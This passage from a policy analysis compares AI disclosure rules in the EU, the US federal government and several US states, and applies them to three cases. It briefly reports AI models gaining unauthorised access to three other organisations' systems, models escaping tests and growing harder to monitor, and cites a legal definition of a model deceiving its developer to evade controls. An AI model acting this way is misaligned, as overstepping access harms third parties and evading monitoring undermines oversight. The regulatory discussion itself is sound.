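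The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's own incidents of unauthorised access are now the first big test of these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the office asked both companies for information after deciding that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

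By December 6, EU officials were assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A company with $10 billion in sales could be fined up to $300 million, whereas New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The code ties its main reports to when a model goes on the market, and a model that escapes from a test may not be on the market yet. But the code also asks signatories to track incidents over a model's whole life, including its development.

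Some of the code's supporters doubt that the AI Office can use what it receives. The drafting chairs asked for many more staff and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people. Uuk also describes an open letter calling for full enforcement, written by three European non-profits and joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Their objection is strong because an unredacted report can still be wrong. Anthropic, for example, didn't know about one of its own incidents until it searched its transcripts a second time.

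### The US federal government

The federal government has no comparable disclosure law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

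The public knows very little about how this testing works. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still declining to release details. If officials test a model and let the developer release it, outsiders can't tell what the officials looked for or how much they saw. The approval could make people trust the model more without giving them a better reason to.

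Members of Congress have proposed three main bills, none of them law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place. They would affect disclosure in different ways:

| Proposal | What it could mean for disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
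| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so it would have to satisfy the regulator first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act would probably reveal the most to the government, since an evaluator inside a company could ask about records that the company had not thought to submit. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Under all three, how much the public learned would depend mainly on whether the regulator published its findings, or at least reported when a developer's public account had left out something important.

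### Standards that developers could adopt now

Researchers and companies have proposed several standards that don't depend on a new law. The oldest grew out of the argument over GPT-2, when OpenAI's staged release set a precedent for giving access gradually while studying misuse. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking researchers to discuss the wider effects of their work in their papers. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made recommendations for researchers, their managers and conference organisers.

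These norms encourage people to think about harm before they publish, but they can't determine how much detail to withhold. They are also weak against competition, since a single group can publish anyway, as happened with GPT-2. Staged release has lasted better than the rest, probably because it suits companies that sell access. Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos Preview followed a similar pattern, although the company controlled the model throughout and could have stopped at any stage.

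STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, is much more specific. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It began with tests for chemical and biological risks. A developer that follows it explains what a test measures and why that matters, how it got the best performance from the model, how it scored the answers, how people performed on the same test, and how the results affected its decisions.

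STREAM would make low scores more useful. If a developer reports only that its model failed a biology test, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, refused to answer or ran out of time. The details STREAM asks for would help them judge how much the failure shows, without requiring the developer to reveal its training method. However, STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not whether the test is good. Some details of biological tests are dangerous to publish, so a trusted reader would still have to see those parts of the full report.

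In July 2025, before SB 53 passed, Anthropic proposed in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that the law require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, with reasonable redactions, and make it illegal to lie about compliance. SB 53 contains similar duties, and Anthropic endorsed it. The company deserves some credit for supporting rules that bind it, but these rules require little change from Anthropic, which already published both kinds of document. They also let the developer decide what to redact.

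*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more disclosure. It comes from AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, who co-authored OpenAI's final report on GPT-2. Under the paper's four levels of assurance, an audit has to state how much the auditor relied on the company's word. AVERI recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Readers could then tell whether an audit was a quick review of selected documents or a deep investigation.

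The levels would complement the Illinois law, which requires a qualified auditor and access to the relevant material but sets no level of assurance. Two audits could both satisfy the law yet justify very different amounts of confidence. The main practical difficulty is that the top two levels cannot yet be achieved. Deep audits also take time and skilled people. METR, for example, needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study one question.

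None of these standards covers what to do with a dangerous discovery about someone else's technology. In late 2026 cryptographers set up an incident review group to advise on disclosing a break in a widely used cipher. Such a group could help with the problem that caused so much confusion in December by working out what defenders need to know and what attackers could use. It might, for example, have recommended stating a minimum cost for the attack. But it can only advise, and only on findings that someone shows it. If the US government requires security clearances for this work, as it reportedly intends to, some of the best cryptographers might not be allowed to review the findings.

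### The rules applied to three cases

Some of these rules were not yet in force when the events happened. The table shows what they would probably require if they all applied in full:

| Case | California and New York | Illinois | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI announces an olympiad result without the method | Nothing about the method | Nothing public about the method | A high-level account of important new techniques goes to the AI Office, once the model is on the market |
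| Anthropic redacts an entire incident from a risk report | A description and a reason, if the rule covers the report | The same, and an auditor could read the passage | A private report, if the incident was serious |
| Anthropic and OpenAI keep a cryptographic weakness secret | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Test results could go to the AI Office, once the models are on the market |

State laws require a developer to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available for outsiders to use. OpenAI's olympiad model was experimental, so it didn't require one. Even a released model's report doesn't have to describe the method. The rule against misleading statements wouldn't help a sceptic, because it concerns catastrophic risk, which a mathematics score doesn't measure. STREAM covers dangerous abilities, so it wouldn't apply either, and outsiders would still have to wait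 for a competitor to work out how OpenAI got the result.

Whether the redacted incident had to be reported depends on what happened. California counts an event as a critical safety incident only if it involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The incident in which Anthropic's models entered three other organisations' systems would probably not qualify, since nobody reported injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The EU code is more likely to cover that kind of event because it explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

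If the redacted incident qualified in California, Anthropic had to report it to the state within 15 days. The public couldn't read the report, which is exempt from public records law. From 2027, the state will publish yearly figures that combine incidents, without identifying who was involved. New York's equivalent starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A reader of Anthropic's risk report might eventually learn how many incidents there were in California that year, but not whether the redacted one was among them.

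The states' definition of catastrophic risk seems to exclude the cryptographic findings, because a person who uses a model to find a weakness in encryption is supervising it and isn't building a chemical or nuclear weapon. Yet the damage from a successful attack could far exceed $1 billion. The exclusion did no harm in this case because the companies told the US government anyway, but a less cooperative developer might have kept quiet.

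The EU code treats a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as a possible source of systemic risk. Once the unreleased models go on the European market, the AI Office should receive the relevant test results, along with random samples that could in principle contain part of an attack. The companies could withhold this material if a national security law required them to. A request from the NSA might not be enough, because the exception covers only laws. The exception would probably apply if the US government classified the findings.

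Until then, both models are internal, which is where the rules are weakest. The state laws require large developers to publish a general account of how they manage the risks of internal use, and to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. But the laws don't specify what the summary must contain, and it stays confidential. The EU code covers models during development, but a developer that never sells a model may never have to send the AI Office a full report on it. One example is Anthropic's Model 2, which the company used heavily and did not plan to release.
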